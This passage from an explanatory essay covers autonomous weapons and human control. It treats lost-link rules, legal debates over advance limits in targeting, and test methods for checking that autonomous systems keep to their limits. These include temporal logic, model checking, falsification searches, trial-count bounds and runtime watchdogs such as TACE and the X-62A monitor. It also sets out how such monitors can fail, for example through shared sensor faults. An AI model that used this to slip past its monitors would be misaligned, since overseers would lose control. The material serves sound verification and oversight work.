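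Designers then have to decide how the system should treat a person's silence. At PACT's level 4, silence counts as consent, which suits a ship under missile attack. For the launcher beside the school, it should count as a refusal. Treating silence as consent assumes that the person received the question and could have objected. If the link fails, an action that somebody could have stopped becomes fully automatic, as the last column of the PACT table shows. The system should therefore confirm that the link is working before it takes silence as consent.

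A 2012 Department of Defense rule, reproduced by Lawfare, covered semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 directive seems to contain no equivalent sentence. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon preserves much of the rule, but engineers no longer have a separate instruction to design for a lost link, when one would most likely be needed.

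When its link fails, the aircraft might stop all attacks that need a person's approval, climb to regain the link and go home when it reaches its fuel reserve. If it stops attacking altogether, an enemy can protect the launchers with a jammer. A commander could accept that risk, or could let the aircraft continue against launchers in open country for the rest of the window. Either choice is defensible if the commander makes it before take-off, but leaving it to the software after the link fails would be much harder to defend.

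The agent could instead leave the payments server alone, save the logs before the system overwrites them, put up a notice for customers and ring a second engineer. These steps are all easy to undo, and none makes the fault worse. The company still loses orders until somebody wakes up, so it should decide in advance how much it would pay to avoid that, perhaps by having an engineer on shift.

### A satellite that chose its own pictures

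Wide discretion can be reasonable. In July 2025, NASA tested a satellite system that is also called Dynamic Targeting but has nothing to do with weapons. *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that developed the system, explains that clouds can block a satellite's view of the ground up to two-thirds of the time. The test satellite, CogniSAT-6, tilted forward by 40 to 50 degrees to photograph the area ahead, and onboard software identified the clouds and chose where to point the camera. The satellite then tilted back and took the picture. The sequence took 60 to 90 seconds, with no person involved.

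Asking a person first would have defeated the purpose, because the satellite travels 675 km in 90 seconds at 7.5 km/s, and even a short delay could take it past the view. A mistake would do little harm. If the software mistook snow for cloud, scientists would lose one picture, and they could probably try again on a later pass.

The result is the same under all four tests. A missed picture is a permanent but tiny loss. Choosing a gap in the clouds does not reopen any assessment of harm to people. The facts are still current, since a cloud moving at 20 m/s drifts only 1.8 km in 90 seconds. In a test with a single satellite, the choice need not disturb anyone else's plan. The software's limits were also largely physical, because it could point the camera but could not move the satellite out of its orbit or damage what it photographed.

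Some planned uses would need tighter limits. JPL wants to search for wildfires, and if firefighters came to depend on the pictures, skipping one could matter a great deal. Its researchers also plan to have a leading satellite tell others behind it where to look. If that meant cancelling a picture another scientist had booked, the software would be changing someone else's plan, and whoever manages the schedule should decide which picture to take.

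## Whether limits set in advance count as human judgement

Under the decision table, the aircraft may attack a launcher in open country without further human approval if every fact listed at the original approval still holds. The commander chose the area, the time window and the type of target but never saw that launcher. Lawyers, philosophers and governments disagree about whether those earlier choices amount to human judgement over the attack. If those choices don't, the aircraft needs human approval before every attack and must hold fire whenever it loses its communications link.

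Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase in 2013 and applied it to "individual attacks". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of Directive 3000.09, and holds that no single level suits every situation.

### Wood's case for advance limits

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control of a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. The reasoning has five steps:

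1. People can control a tool without supervising it while it works.
2. Before launch, they can limit where and when a weapon operates and what it may attack.
3. If they understand the weapon well enough to foresee its effects and choose suitable limits, its attacks carry out their intentions.
4. People remain responsible for attacks that carry out their intentions.
5. A weapon can therefore be under meaningful human control, and may be permissible to use, without live oversight.

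Ordinary weapons support the claim that control doesn't require supervision. A gunner cannot call back an artillery shell, and nobody supervises an anti-tank mine, yet Wood thinks it's clear that neither is inherently wrong to use.

To show how advance limits work, Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but may confuse a tank with a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers have gone home but enemy tanks are still in the field. They could also add a camera and require every sensor to agree. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, the users might have to switch the vibration sensor off.

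The argument works only if users know all this. Wood says that launching the weapon is not enough, and that competent people must set the rules it follows. Wood takes from Sean Welsh a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out.

Wood holds that a commander who knew the risk was still in control if the weapon hits a bulldozer, much like a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that might contain civilians. This is convincing when the commander foresaw the kind of mistake, but less so when the software fails in a way nobody expected, as it might with a new model of lorry.

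Wood also sets a low bar for control. In Wood's view, someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it criminally. So proof that a commander controlled a weapon does little to show that using it was acceptable. Wood accepts that other legal and moral rules may forbid an attack, assumes that users act in good faith, and thinks that weapons that keep learning in the field probably should not be used. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a lack of live oversight does not by itself make a weapon impermissible.

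Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a stricter test in a 2018 paper. They argue that people control a system meaningfully only if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the situation. Wood replies with the example of a smart thermostat. Its owner, in a thick sweater, forgets that a visiting colleague will fall ill in a cold room, and the thermostat cools the room to suit the owner. Wood says the owner controlled the thermostat but neglected a duty. Wood seems right about the thermostat, but the example also illustrates what worries the critics. An owner in the room would notice the colleague shivering and turn up the heat, whereas nobody is present to notice what a commander forgot when setting the limits.

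Wood's strongest point may be that live decisions are not always better than limits set in advance. Officers who defer to software that recommends targets can approve attacks without judging them, which Wood calls "offloading" their will. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study behaved similarly, though they had little at stake. By contrast, an officer who sets limits for a weapon has to think about the whole mission beforehand. That advantage disappears if planning software proposes the limits and the officer simply accepts them.

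### Targets that appear after the planning

The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. In reply, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* rejects control that ends at the planning stage.

They say human control should stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, ensure that somebody is answerable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives and property. Planning can serve these purposes for deliberate targets. They call planning "largely unhelpful" for targets of opportunity, because the weapon finds the target after the planners have finished. The state still has a duty to protect civilians but has given up its means of influencing what happens to them. The problem is worse for weapons that circle for long periods, since conditions can change completely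 after launch.

The aid convoy that drove into the surveyed zone is an example of this. The commander's judgement about the zone was sound at two o'clock, but it was out of date by three because the convoy had entered.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. They make the two highest levels the default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions.

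| Level | Who does what | When they might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | For deliberate targets, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present, as in some deserts |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | For defending occupied sites and vehicles, for example against incoming shells |
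| 5 | Software selects and attacks with nobody involved after launch | Never |

The missile-hunting aircraft would normally need level 2, or level 3 over empty desert. Without a radio link, only level 5 is possible, so it would have to hold fire. Under Wood's argument, it could still fire if the commander had chosen the limits well.

Wood objects that requiring live control would outlaw missile defences that states have used for decades. This objection works against a rule that covers every attack, but less well against Amoroso and Tamburrini, who make an exception for such defences. Their exception still requires a person who can stop the weapon, and some attacks arrive too fast for that. They concede this in a footnote and suggest separate rules for such cases.

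Wood also says that precautions must increase with the time and distance between releasing a weapon and hitting the target. On this view, the commander in the convoy case chose poor limits when better ones were available, such as a survey that expires after 15 minutes. That is a fair answer for convoys, but only because somebody anticipated the problem. Advance limits are easiest to defend on short missions, in places with few civilians, against targets that are hard to mistake for anything else. A drone that circles for hours above a main road meets none of those conditions.

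Surrender is a harder case for Wood (2026). *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the duty to attack only lawful targets governs how people use weapons and does not rule out whole types of weapon. But the same body of law protects enemies whom an attacker should recognise as surrendering, and Wood accepts that a person or system carrying out an attack must be able to recognise and respond to a surrender. A launcher's crew might climb out with their hands up 20 minutes after the aircraft took off. The aircraft could not detect this from limits on area, time or number, so it would have to recognise the gesture itself or hold fire whenever it saw anyone outside the vehicle.

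### Must somebody decide each case?

In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti compare a state at war to a public authority with power over individuals. Under administrative law, officials who have discretion must use it, and may not bind themselves to a rule in advance and then apply it mechanically. Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that a state binds itself in this way when it programs a weapon and lets the program decide. They conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful even if the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, because the state owes each person it might kill a fresh human decision.

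Unlike arguments about error rates, this one explains why someone might object even to well-chosen limits. But the treaties on the conduct of war do not state a duty to reconsider each case, and many governments would resist importing one from administrative law. The argument may also rule out anti-tank mines, which are not generally illegal even though nobody reconsiders the case when a tank drives over one.

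Administrative law also lets officials follow a general policy if they remain open to exceptions. An aircraft that refers a launcher beside a school to a commander comes closer to that standard than one that attacks everything on its list, but it still cannot refer an exception that neither its designers nor its commander foresaw.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher defend the opposite view in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argue that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It forbids some conceivable designs, such as one that nobody could direct at a specific military target. Whether the rest are lawful depends on how people use them, so a weapon that is bad at recognising civilians could still be lawful where no civilians are present. They see no good reason in law or policy for a complete ban.

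They make a good case that the law does not forbid autonomous weapons as a class. That conclusion does not settle who must check a particular vehicle before the aircraft attacks it, or when they must do so.

### Choosing a class and choosing a target

Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a commander who approves attacks on all mobile launchers in an area has done part of the selecting. NATO doctrine treats target selection as a long process in which staff narrow down a pool of candidates. Choosing a class of target is an early stage, and the aircraft completes the process when it picks one vehicle.

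This matters because the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object, not to its class. In the paper's example, which also fits the invented aircraft, knowing that rocket launchers are military objects does not show that the object on the sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry.

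Court decisions support this reading. In the 2009 appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the judges did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful. It seems to follow that approving an engagement zone cannot establish that any particular vehicle inside it is a lawful target.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose the search area contains three launchers and 20 civilian lookalikes, and the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of lookalikes for them. On average it will make 2.7 correct matches and 0.2 wrong ones, so about 93% of its matches will be launchers. But if all three launchers left before the aircraft arrived, every match will be a civilian vehicle, even though the commander's approval is the same.

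Sari divides verification into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was checked. With the Harpy drone, people make the legal decision before launch, when they choose which radars count as hostile. The Harpy does much of the rest, but its task is fairly modest because it recognises a radar by the signal that makes it a target and attacks at once.

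The other example is based on Rafael's SPICE-250, a guided bomb that can recognise targets. The crew normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a version sent to search for several kinds of vehicle. It would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant characteristics, and it would have to keep track of the right vehicle until impact. If it could adjust its own description of a target, it might even begin to redo the legal assessment. The missile-hunting aircraft is more like this bomb than like the Harpy.

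Sari concludes that people cannot complete the duty to verify targets before launch, because part of it concerns an object that nobody has found yet. This conflicts with the ICRC's position that people must make the legal assessments themselves and, for an autonomous weapon, must make them at activation for every strike that might follow. Sari replies that this position would make all autonomous weapons unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim. The consistent choices are to accept that result, as Lieblich and Benvenisti do, or to let machines carry out some of the verification while people remain legally bound by the duty.

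The ICRC could answer that the duty is to do everything feasible to verify targets, and that a commander might meet it by narrowing the limits until almost anything the weapon matched would be a lawful target. But verification would then be a forecast, which fits poorly with a rule about particular objects, so Sari has the stronger argument.

The same problem affects proportionality, because nobody can compare civilian harm with military advantage before knowing what the weapon will hit and where. Sari sees three options after launch. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, which most specialists think is beyond current systems. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which makes it less useful. The decision table combines the first and third options. The aircraft refers the launcher beside the school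 to a person and holds fire if nobody answers.

Sari argues that if a person could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine, the law requires that person's involvement, other things being equal. The law does not require it if the delay from involving them would destroy the military advantage and the machine is accurate enough. So a commander may have to check a launcher while the link to the aircraft works but not after it fails. This could reward an armed force for sending aircraft without a good link, so the force should have to justify the decision to send one.

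### The Geneva talks

Governments have been negotiating over the same question in the GGE on LAWS, whose December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft included limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements as one way to provide this, but they did not replace other forms of human judgement, and it also included a person's assessment of the legal obligations and a means of deactivating the weapon in time.

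The draft also stated that a weapon can count as autonomous even when a person has set the parameters of its targets. According to Sari, the June 2026 version added that human judgement and control need not mean constant direct control. It kept the clause about a person assessing legal obligations, which Sari finds ambiguous. The clause could mean that somebody must answer for the assessment or must personally make it.

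The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 states had joined the consensus on the experts' final report of 4 September 2026 (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the result at a preparatory meeting a few days later and said that the agreed elements require human control and judgement and specify how people exercise them (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

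The earlier drafts, including the December list of limits, show what states were discussing but may not match the exact wording they finally accepted. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption.

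States also interpret the resulting text differently. In the United Nations transcripts, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to begin.

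Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) had asked for stricter limits. It wanted states to keep the elements already in the draft, ban autonomous weapons that target people directly, and allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature. The last limit would make a commander's advance judgement more dependable, because the status of such objects rarely changes after take-off.

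The experts, who met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed on these elements without deciding whether the elements should become a binding treaty. According to the chair's statement in the United Nations transcript, they recommended that the convention's review conference in November 2026 endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work continues.

### What testing could settle

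Some of these disagreements concern facts, and some concern what law or morality demands. Most contain a mixture of both.

| Disagreement | What a test could show | What people would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Can the weapon verify its own targets? | How often it makes mistakes in stated conditions | How much certainty an attack requires |
| Does live approval protect civilians? | How many mistakes officers catch and how long they take | Whether a person must approve even if this prevents no mistakes |
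| How long does a plan remain valid? | How quickly civilian traffic in the area changes | How much risk a commander may accept on older information |
| Do commanders understand the weapon? | How well they predict its behaviour in trials | Whether foreseeing the general result is enough |
| Can anyone be held responsible? | Whether investigators can trace a staged error to a decision | Who deserves blame for an error that nobody foresaw |

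Trials cannot settle how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful, however precisely they measure a system's accuracy. Suppose trials confirmed that 93% of the aircraft's matches were launchers. Sari reports that Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, so 93% would be more than enough. France requires "reasonable certainty", and whether 93% meets that standard is open to argument. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocol, even slight doubt requires attackers to seek more information, so the aircraft would have to look again. Sari thinks it is a mistake to search for a fixed threshold, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the harm an error would do.

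Suppose instead that trials showed the aircraft making half as many wrong attacks as trained crews in the same conditions. Wood and Sari would have a stronger case for using it in those conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have less reason to fear malfunctions, but they would still object that no moral agent had made the decision. Lieblich and Benvenisti's objection would not change. If the aircraft made twice as many wrong attacks as the crews, all of them would have grounds to oppose using it there.

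## Testing whether a system stays within its limits

Testers can use trials to measure how often the missile-hunting aircraft breaks its limits only if they have agreed exactly what counts as a violation. Suppose its orders are to stay in the approved area and engage only approved target types. These orders don't specify when the limits start and stop applying, or whether attacking a lorry is a violation if the aircraft's software mistook it for a launcher. Testers need a rule precise enough that they can tell from a flight record whether the aircraft broke it.

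### Writing the limit as a rule over time

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at different times. The aircraft's orders become

□[0,40] (inArea ∧ (attack → approved))

- □[0,40] means "at every moment from 0 to 40 minutes".
- inArea is true when the aircraft is inside the approved area.
- ∧ means "and".
- attack is true at the moment when the aircraft releases a weapon.
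- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well".
- approved is true when the object under attack belongs to an approved type.

In words, the aircraft must stay inside the area for the full 40 minutes and may attack only targets of an approved type.

The position of the square matters because the formula attack → □ approved, evaluated at the start of the mission, requires approval only if the aircraft attacks at that moment. It would allow any attack a minute later, approved or not.

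An aircraft that circled for 40 minutes and found nothing would satisfy the rule perfectly. Testers therefore usually add something that the system has to achieve, using the symbol ◇, which means "at some moment". For example, ◇[0,40] searched requires the aircraft to finish its search within 40 minutes. The two symbols can also describe a fallback:

□ (linkLost → ◇[0,60] headingHome)

Here the times are in seconds, so the aircraft must turn for home within a minute whenever it loses its link. The deadline makes a violation detectable, as it does in the rule on reporting a position.

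Some requirements do not fit this form. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must take the shortest permitted path. A record of one run shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether a shorter permitted path existed. A tester has to compare the run with the alternatives to judge that.

### What the tester has to observe

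A test oracle is what a tester uses to decide whether behaviour was correct. The oracle for the aircraft's rule needs the aircraft's true position, the time of every weapon release and the real identity of every object attacked.

Testers need a record that is independent of the aircraft's own log, because the log would repeat any error in the position the aircraft gets from satellites. On a test range, a ground radar can track the aircraft, and the testers know which vehicles are launchers because they parked them there. In a simulation, the simulator has the true positions and vehicle types.

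The log is still useful for finding the cause of a violation. If the aircraft attacked a lorry that its log lists as a launcher, the recognition software misidentified it. If the log lists it as a lorry, the software identified it correctly and the component that should have blocked the attack failed.

The oracle also has to take measurements often enough to catch brief violations. An aircraft flying at 30 m/s could cut 20 m across a corner of a no-fly area in two-thirds of a second, and a tracker that recorded its position once a second might miss the violation.

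For the software agent that may delete only files with a backup, a tester should try to restore each deleted file from its backup. This is necessary because the agent's report that a backup exists may come from the same faulty check that allowed the deletion.

With a rule and an oracle, testers can choose among four methods, which differ in what a clean result means.

| Method | What a clean result shows | What it assumes |
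|---|---|---|
| Model checking: exploring every state of a simplified model | Nothing the model can do breaks the rule | The model matches the real system |
| Falsification: searching simulations for a violation | The search found no violation, though one may exist | The simulator behaves like the real system |
| Statistical testing: counting violations in many trials | The violation rate is probably below a certain figure | The trials are independent and resemble real missions |
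| Live testing under a monitor: running the real system with protection | The real system kept the rule on those occasions | The monitor and its fallback work |

### Model checking and the Rules of the Air

A state is one combination of values for everything in the model. If a model records which of 400 grid squares the aircraft is in, which of 40 minutes it has reached and whether it has made zero, one or two attacks, there are 48,000 states. A computer can explore all of them in moments. If the model also records whether the aircraft has seen each of 20 lorries, the number rises about a millionfold, to 50 billion. Engineers therefore leave out whatever they think the rule does not depend on.

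The check can end in three ways. The checker may confirm that the model satisfies the rule, find a counterexample (a sequence of steps that breaks the rule), or run out of time or memory before reaching an answer.

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied the method to the control software of an uncrewed aircraft. They reasoned that software replacing a pilot should follow the rules that a pilot must follow. Britain's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and the team chose three:

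- When two aircraft approach head-on, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi without permission.

The first two rules can conflict, so the team's formula for left turns makes an exception when another aircraft is approaching. In the model, a decision-making program receives messages from a collision sensor, a navigation program and air traffic control. The sensor and the navigation program can send alerts at any time, so the checker tries every order in which the alerts might arrive. The model satisfied all three rules.

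The team then built a more elaborate version with 44 plans for different situations and deliberately introduced an error. The faulty program no longer gave avoiding a collision priority over navigation, so it would turn right to avoid another aircraft and then turn left again to stay on course. The checker found the fault, but checking one rule took minutes or hours, compared with milliseconds in the simpler version.

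The elaborate version was also checked against a slightly different kind of rule, one that limits sensed values. For head-on approaches, whenever the program has recorded an approaching aircraft, it must also have recorded its own direction as right. The program could therefore fly straight at an aircraft its sensor had missed and still satisfy the rule.

The team let the program turn left if the approaching aircraft was also starting to turn to its left, as a sensible pilot would. That broke the rule as written, so they changed the formula to depend on the other aircraft's intention. The change was reasonable, but it shows that the value of a proof depends on how well people choose what to prove.

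In a follow-up, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the list to 23 properties, 15 of them based on interviews with experts about good piloting. They also added distances to the model and proved that the simulated aircraft would always stay at least 500 feet from an intruder. One property failed at first, and the team used the failure to find and correct an error in the program.

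More recent work at NASA suggests that finding errors may be the method's main practical value. Humphrey and Muñoz (2024), in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, modelled part of a decision-making system that was not behaving as expected. In the first version of the model, the aircraft took off but never began its flight plan, because the software was never notified that the flight phase had started. After they fixed that, the software kept resending the same flight plan. After they fixed that too, the checker showed that when landing interrupted the flight plan, the software skipped the step that should have switched the plan off. The fourth version passed, but it covered a flight plan of fixed length and left out the modules for geofences and other air traffic, so the result is evidence about the core logic only.

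Nobody can model image-recognition software in this way, because no formula defines what a launcher looks like. An engineer can avoid the problem by letting the recognition software in the model give any answer at any moment. If the checker still finds no way for the aircraft to make a third attack, the cap of two holds however badly the recognition performs. This approach cannot show that the aircraft attacks only launchers, since that depends on the recognition being right. The same approach suits a permission system, whose model can allow the software agent to propose any command.

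### Falsification and the distance score

Falsification software runs the system in a simulator and searches for a combination of conditions that makes it break the rule, since nobody can simulate every combination. The simulator can include wind, braking and other continuous quantities that model checkers handle poorly.

The search scores each simulated run to track whether it is getting closer to a violation. Researchers call this score robustness. *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018), one of many works that use it, defines robustness for a simple limit as the margin between the measured value and the limit.

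For a rule that must hold throughout a run, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that starts at rest and must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. If v(t) is the speed at time t, the score is

ρ = min (120 − v(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 20

A run that peaks at 112 scores 8, and one that peaks at 123 scores −3. A negative score is a violation. The search varies how hard the simulated driver presses the throttle and brake, keeps the changes that lower the score, and stops when the score falls below zero.

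A geofence works the same way, with the distance to the boundary as the margin. For the drone that flies at 30 m/s with a 115 m buffer, which allows for a position error of 10 m, the search might proceed like this:

| Run | Position error | Braking rate | Distance from the line when the drone stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 2 | 5 m | 5 m/s² | 5 m |
| 3 | 5 m | 4.6 m/s² | −2.8 m |

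Run 2 scores lower than run 1, so the search keeps the position error and changes something else. In run 3, a heavy load weakens the brakes by 8%, and the drone crosses the line even though its position error is only half what the designers allowed for. Random tests might take a long time to combine a heavy load with a position error like this one.

The limit on target type is harder to score, because an object either is a launcher or is not. A tester can use the software's confidence instead. If the aircraft attacks when the software is at least 90% confident that an object is a launcher, a lorry that it rates at 60% leaves a margin of 30 percentage points. The search can then vary the fog, the angle of the sun and the lorry's load to find a scene that reduces the margin to zero.

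A search can also get stuck. It may find the worst wind for the northern edge of a geofence, where no small change lowers the score further, while the violation is at a southern corner. The experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used rules for which a standard search found a violation in 55% to 90% of attempts. The other attempts found none, even though one existed.

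Repeating the search from different starting points helps if each attempt has a reasonable chance of finding the fault. If that chance is 55%, ten independent attempts will all fail only about once in 3,000 times. If the fault is so obscure that the chance is 1%, all ten will fail about 90% of the time, and the testers will have no way to tell which case they are in.

### How many clean trials are enough

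Neither method so far gives a violation rate. To estimate one, testers can run many trials under conditions drawn at random from those they expect in use. If the true chance of a violation is p per trial, the chance that n independent trials are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose all n trials were clean. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a good result would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

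p ≈ 3/n

To show that a system exceeds its limits in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, testers need about 3,000 trials with no violations. If each trial were a 40-minute flight, that would take 2,000 flying hours.

Violations can still be likely over a long period even if the rate is within the bound. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 missions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An armed force that flew ten missions a day would probably see a violation within a few months.

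A system that meets the requirement can also fail the test. A system with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still have a 26% chance of at least one violation in 3,000 trials. With one violation, the testers would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same bound. They should decide on such an extension beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will overstate its confidence. If engineers correct the fault instead, the trials must start again because the system has changed.

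Independence between trials is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 landscapes, each flown 100 times. If the software's mistakes depend mainly on the landscape, the testers effectively have closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. The lorries with folded cranes that look like missiles cause the same difficulty. A test set without that model of lorry would give a low figure that didn't apply in a region where the model is common.

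### TACE: a watchdog for test flights

Testers can afford to run thousands of trials in simulation, but a simulation leaves out whatever its designers did not think of. Flying the real aircraft avoids that problem, but a fault could cause a crash. Testers therefore fly with a runtime monitor that can take control.

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built TACE (Safe Testing of Autonomy in Complex Interactive Environments) for test ranges. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes its main component, a "watchdog" that sits between the software under test and the autopilot. Before the flight, the test director sets the limits and the response to each violation. When the aircraft breaks a limit, the watchdog cuts off the software under test and sends its own commands to the autopilot.

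At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the team flew ten planned scenarios with small aircraft. The watchdog checked the distance to other aircraft, the radio link, the boundaries of the permitted area, and the aircraft's own limits, such as its maximum bank angle. In one scenario, two aircraft searched for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and sent the vehicle's position to the other, which flew over to help and came too close to the first. The watchdog then sent the two aircraft to different waiting points.

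Because the vehicle was simulated, the team could test a search in real flight without putting anything on the ground at risk. Lutz and colleagues do not report how often the watchdog stepped in overall. Even a full count would be of little use for estimating how often the search software would break its limits on an ordinary mission, because the scenarios were meant to trigger the watchdog.

### The X-62A flights

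The US Air Force has run more ambitious tests with the X-62A, the modified F-16 that Singletary's team used for its geofence flights. From late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let software trained by machine learning fly the aircraft. In 2023, the software fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

An automatic system and onboard safety pilots protected the flights. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots could also disconnect the software themselves.

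Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and says the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. This result is encouraging but limited, because it covers only the dogfights and Kohler gives no figure for how often the automatic system stepped in.

The safety pilots also had very little time to react. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart, so protection at that range depended mostly on the automatic system and on rules agreed before the flight.

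The 21 flights also don't count as 21 trials of one system, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. Even 21 independent flights of unchanged software, all without a violation, would leave an upper bound of about 13% on the violation rate.

Live flights are better at revealing what simulations got wrong. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the early flights but found some differences from the simulated results. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that the X-62A flew in April 2026 with improved safety rules that should stop autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by their users, but does not say how often the rules were triggered.

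### Why the monitor needs its own tests

If the software under test never approaches a limit, the monitor never acts, and testers cannot tell from a flight without violations whether it would have worked. They have to trigger the monitor deliberately. Singletary and colleagues had their pilot do this, in one test several times over ten minutes.

Testing the software and the monitor separately can also take far fewer trials. Suppose a commander wants violations on fewer than 1 mission in 100,000. Testing the whole system would take about 300,000 missions without a violation. But 3,000 violation-free missions with the monitor off could show that the software alone would commit a violation on fewer than 1 mission in 1,000, and 300 provoked violations, all caught, could show that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in 100,000 after 3,300 trials, with at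 least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor catches the software's real mistakes at least as reliably as the provoked ones. If both rely on the same satellite receiver, one false signal can send the software over the boundary and keep the monitor from detecting it. TACE's designers tried to avoid such shared failures. At Edwards, the monitor ran on its own processor, and a patent by Scheidt (2016), *System for testing of autonomy in complex environments*, describes a monitor with its own navigation equipment and radio.

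Testers need to count **false alarms** separately, on flights where nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 24,000 checks in a 40-minute mission. If each check had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, about 21% of missions would end early for no reason. The designers could require two alarming readings in a row, which would delay the response by a tenth of a second and add 3 m to the buffer at 30 m/s.

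A monitor can also correctly detect a danger but intervene too early or too abruptly. Singletary and colleagues found that their monitor intervened while the aircraft was still relatively far from the minimum altitude. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, control shifted rapidly between pilot and monitor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down. The aircraft stayed within the limit, so a test that recorded only violations would have missed the problem.

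**Failed sensors** are another case that ordinary flights rarely cover, so testers should cause the failures deliberately.

| Failure | Why it is dangerous | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The position signal disappears | The monitor cannot tell where the boundary is | Start the fallback within a set time |
| The position freezes | The aircraft seems to stay safely inside | Notice that a moving aircraft's position has stopped changing |
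| The position drifts slowly | Each new reading looks plausible | Compare it with a second source |
| The monitor's processor stops | Nothing is checking the limits | Nothing, so a separate timer must start the fallback |

**The fallback** can fail even when the monitor detects the problem in time. Testers should start it from the worst conditions in which it might be needed, such as top speed with a strong tailwind, and should also test the handover to it. The NASA software had a handover fault, in which it failed to switch off its flight plan when landing began. A fallback that is safe for one aircraft may also be dangerous for two, so TACE sent its pair to different waiting points.

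For the software agent, the permission system is the monitor. Testers can send it forbidden commands without waiting for the agent to propose them, and send it ordinary commands to count how many it wrongly refuses. They can disconnect the backup server to see whether the system still lets the agent delete files when it cannot check for a backup copy. Since the fallback is to wake the engineer, they should also test whether the system can reach the engineer by phone in the middle of the night.

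## What test results say about the system in use

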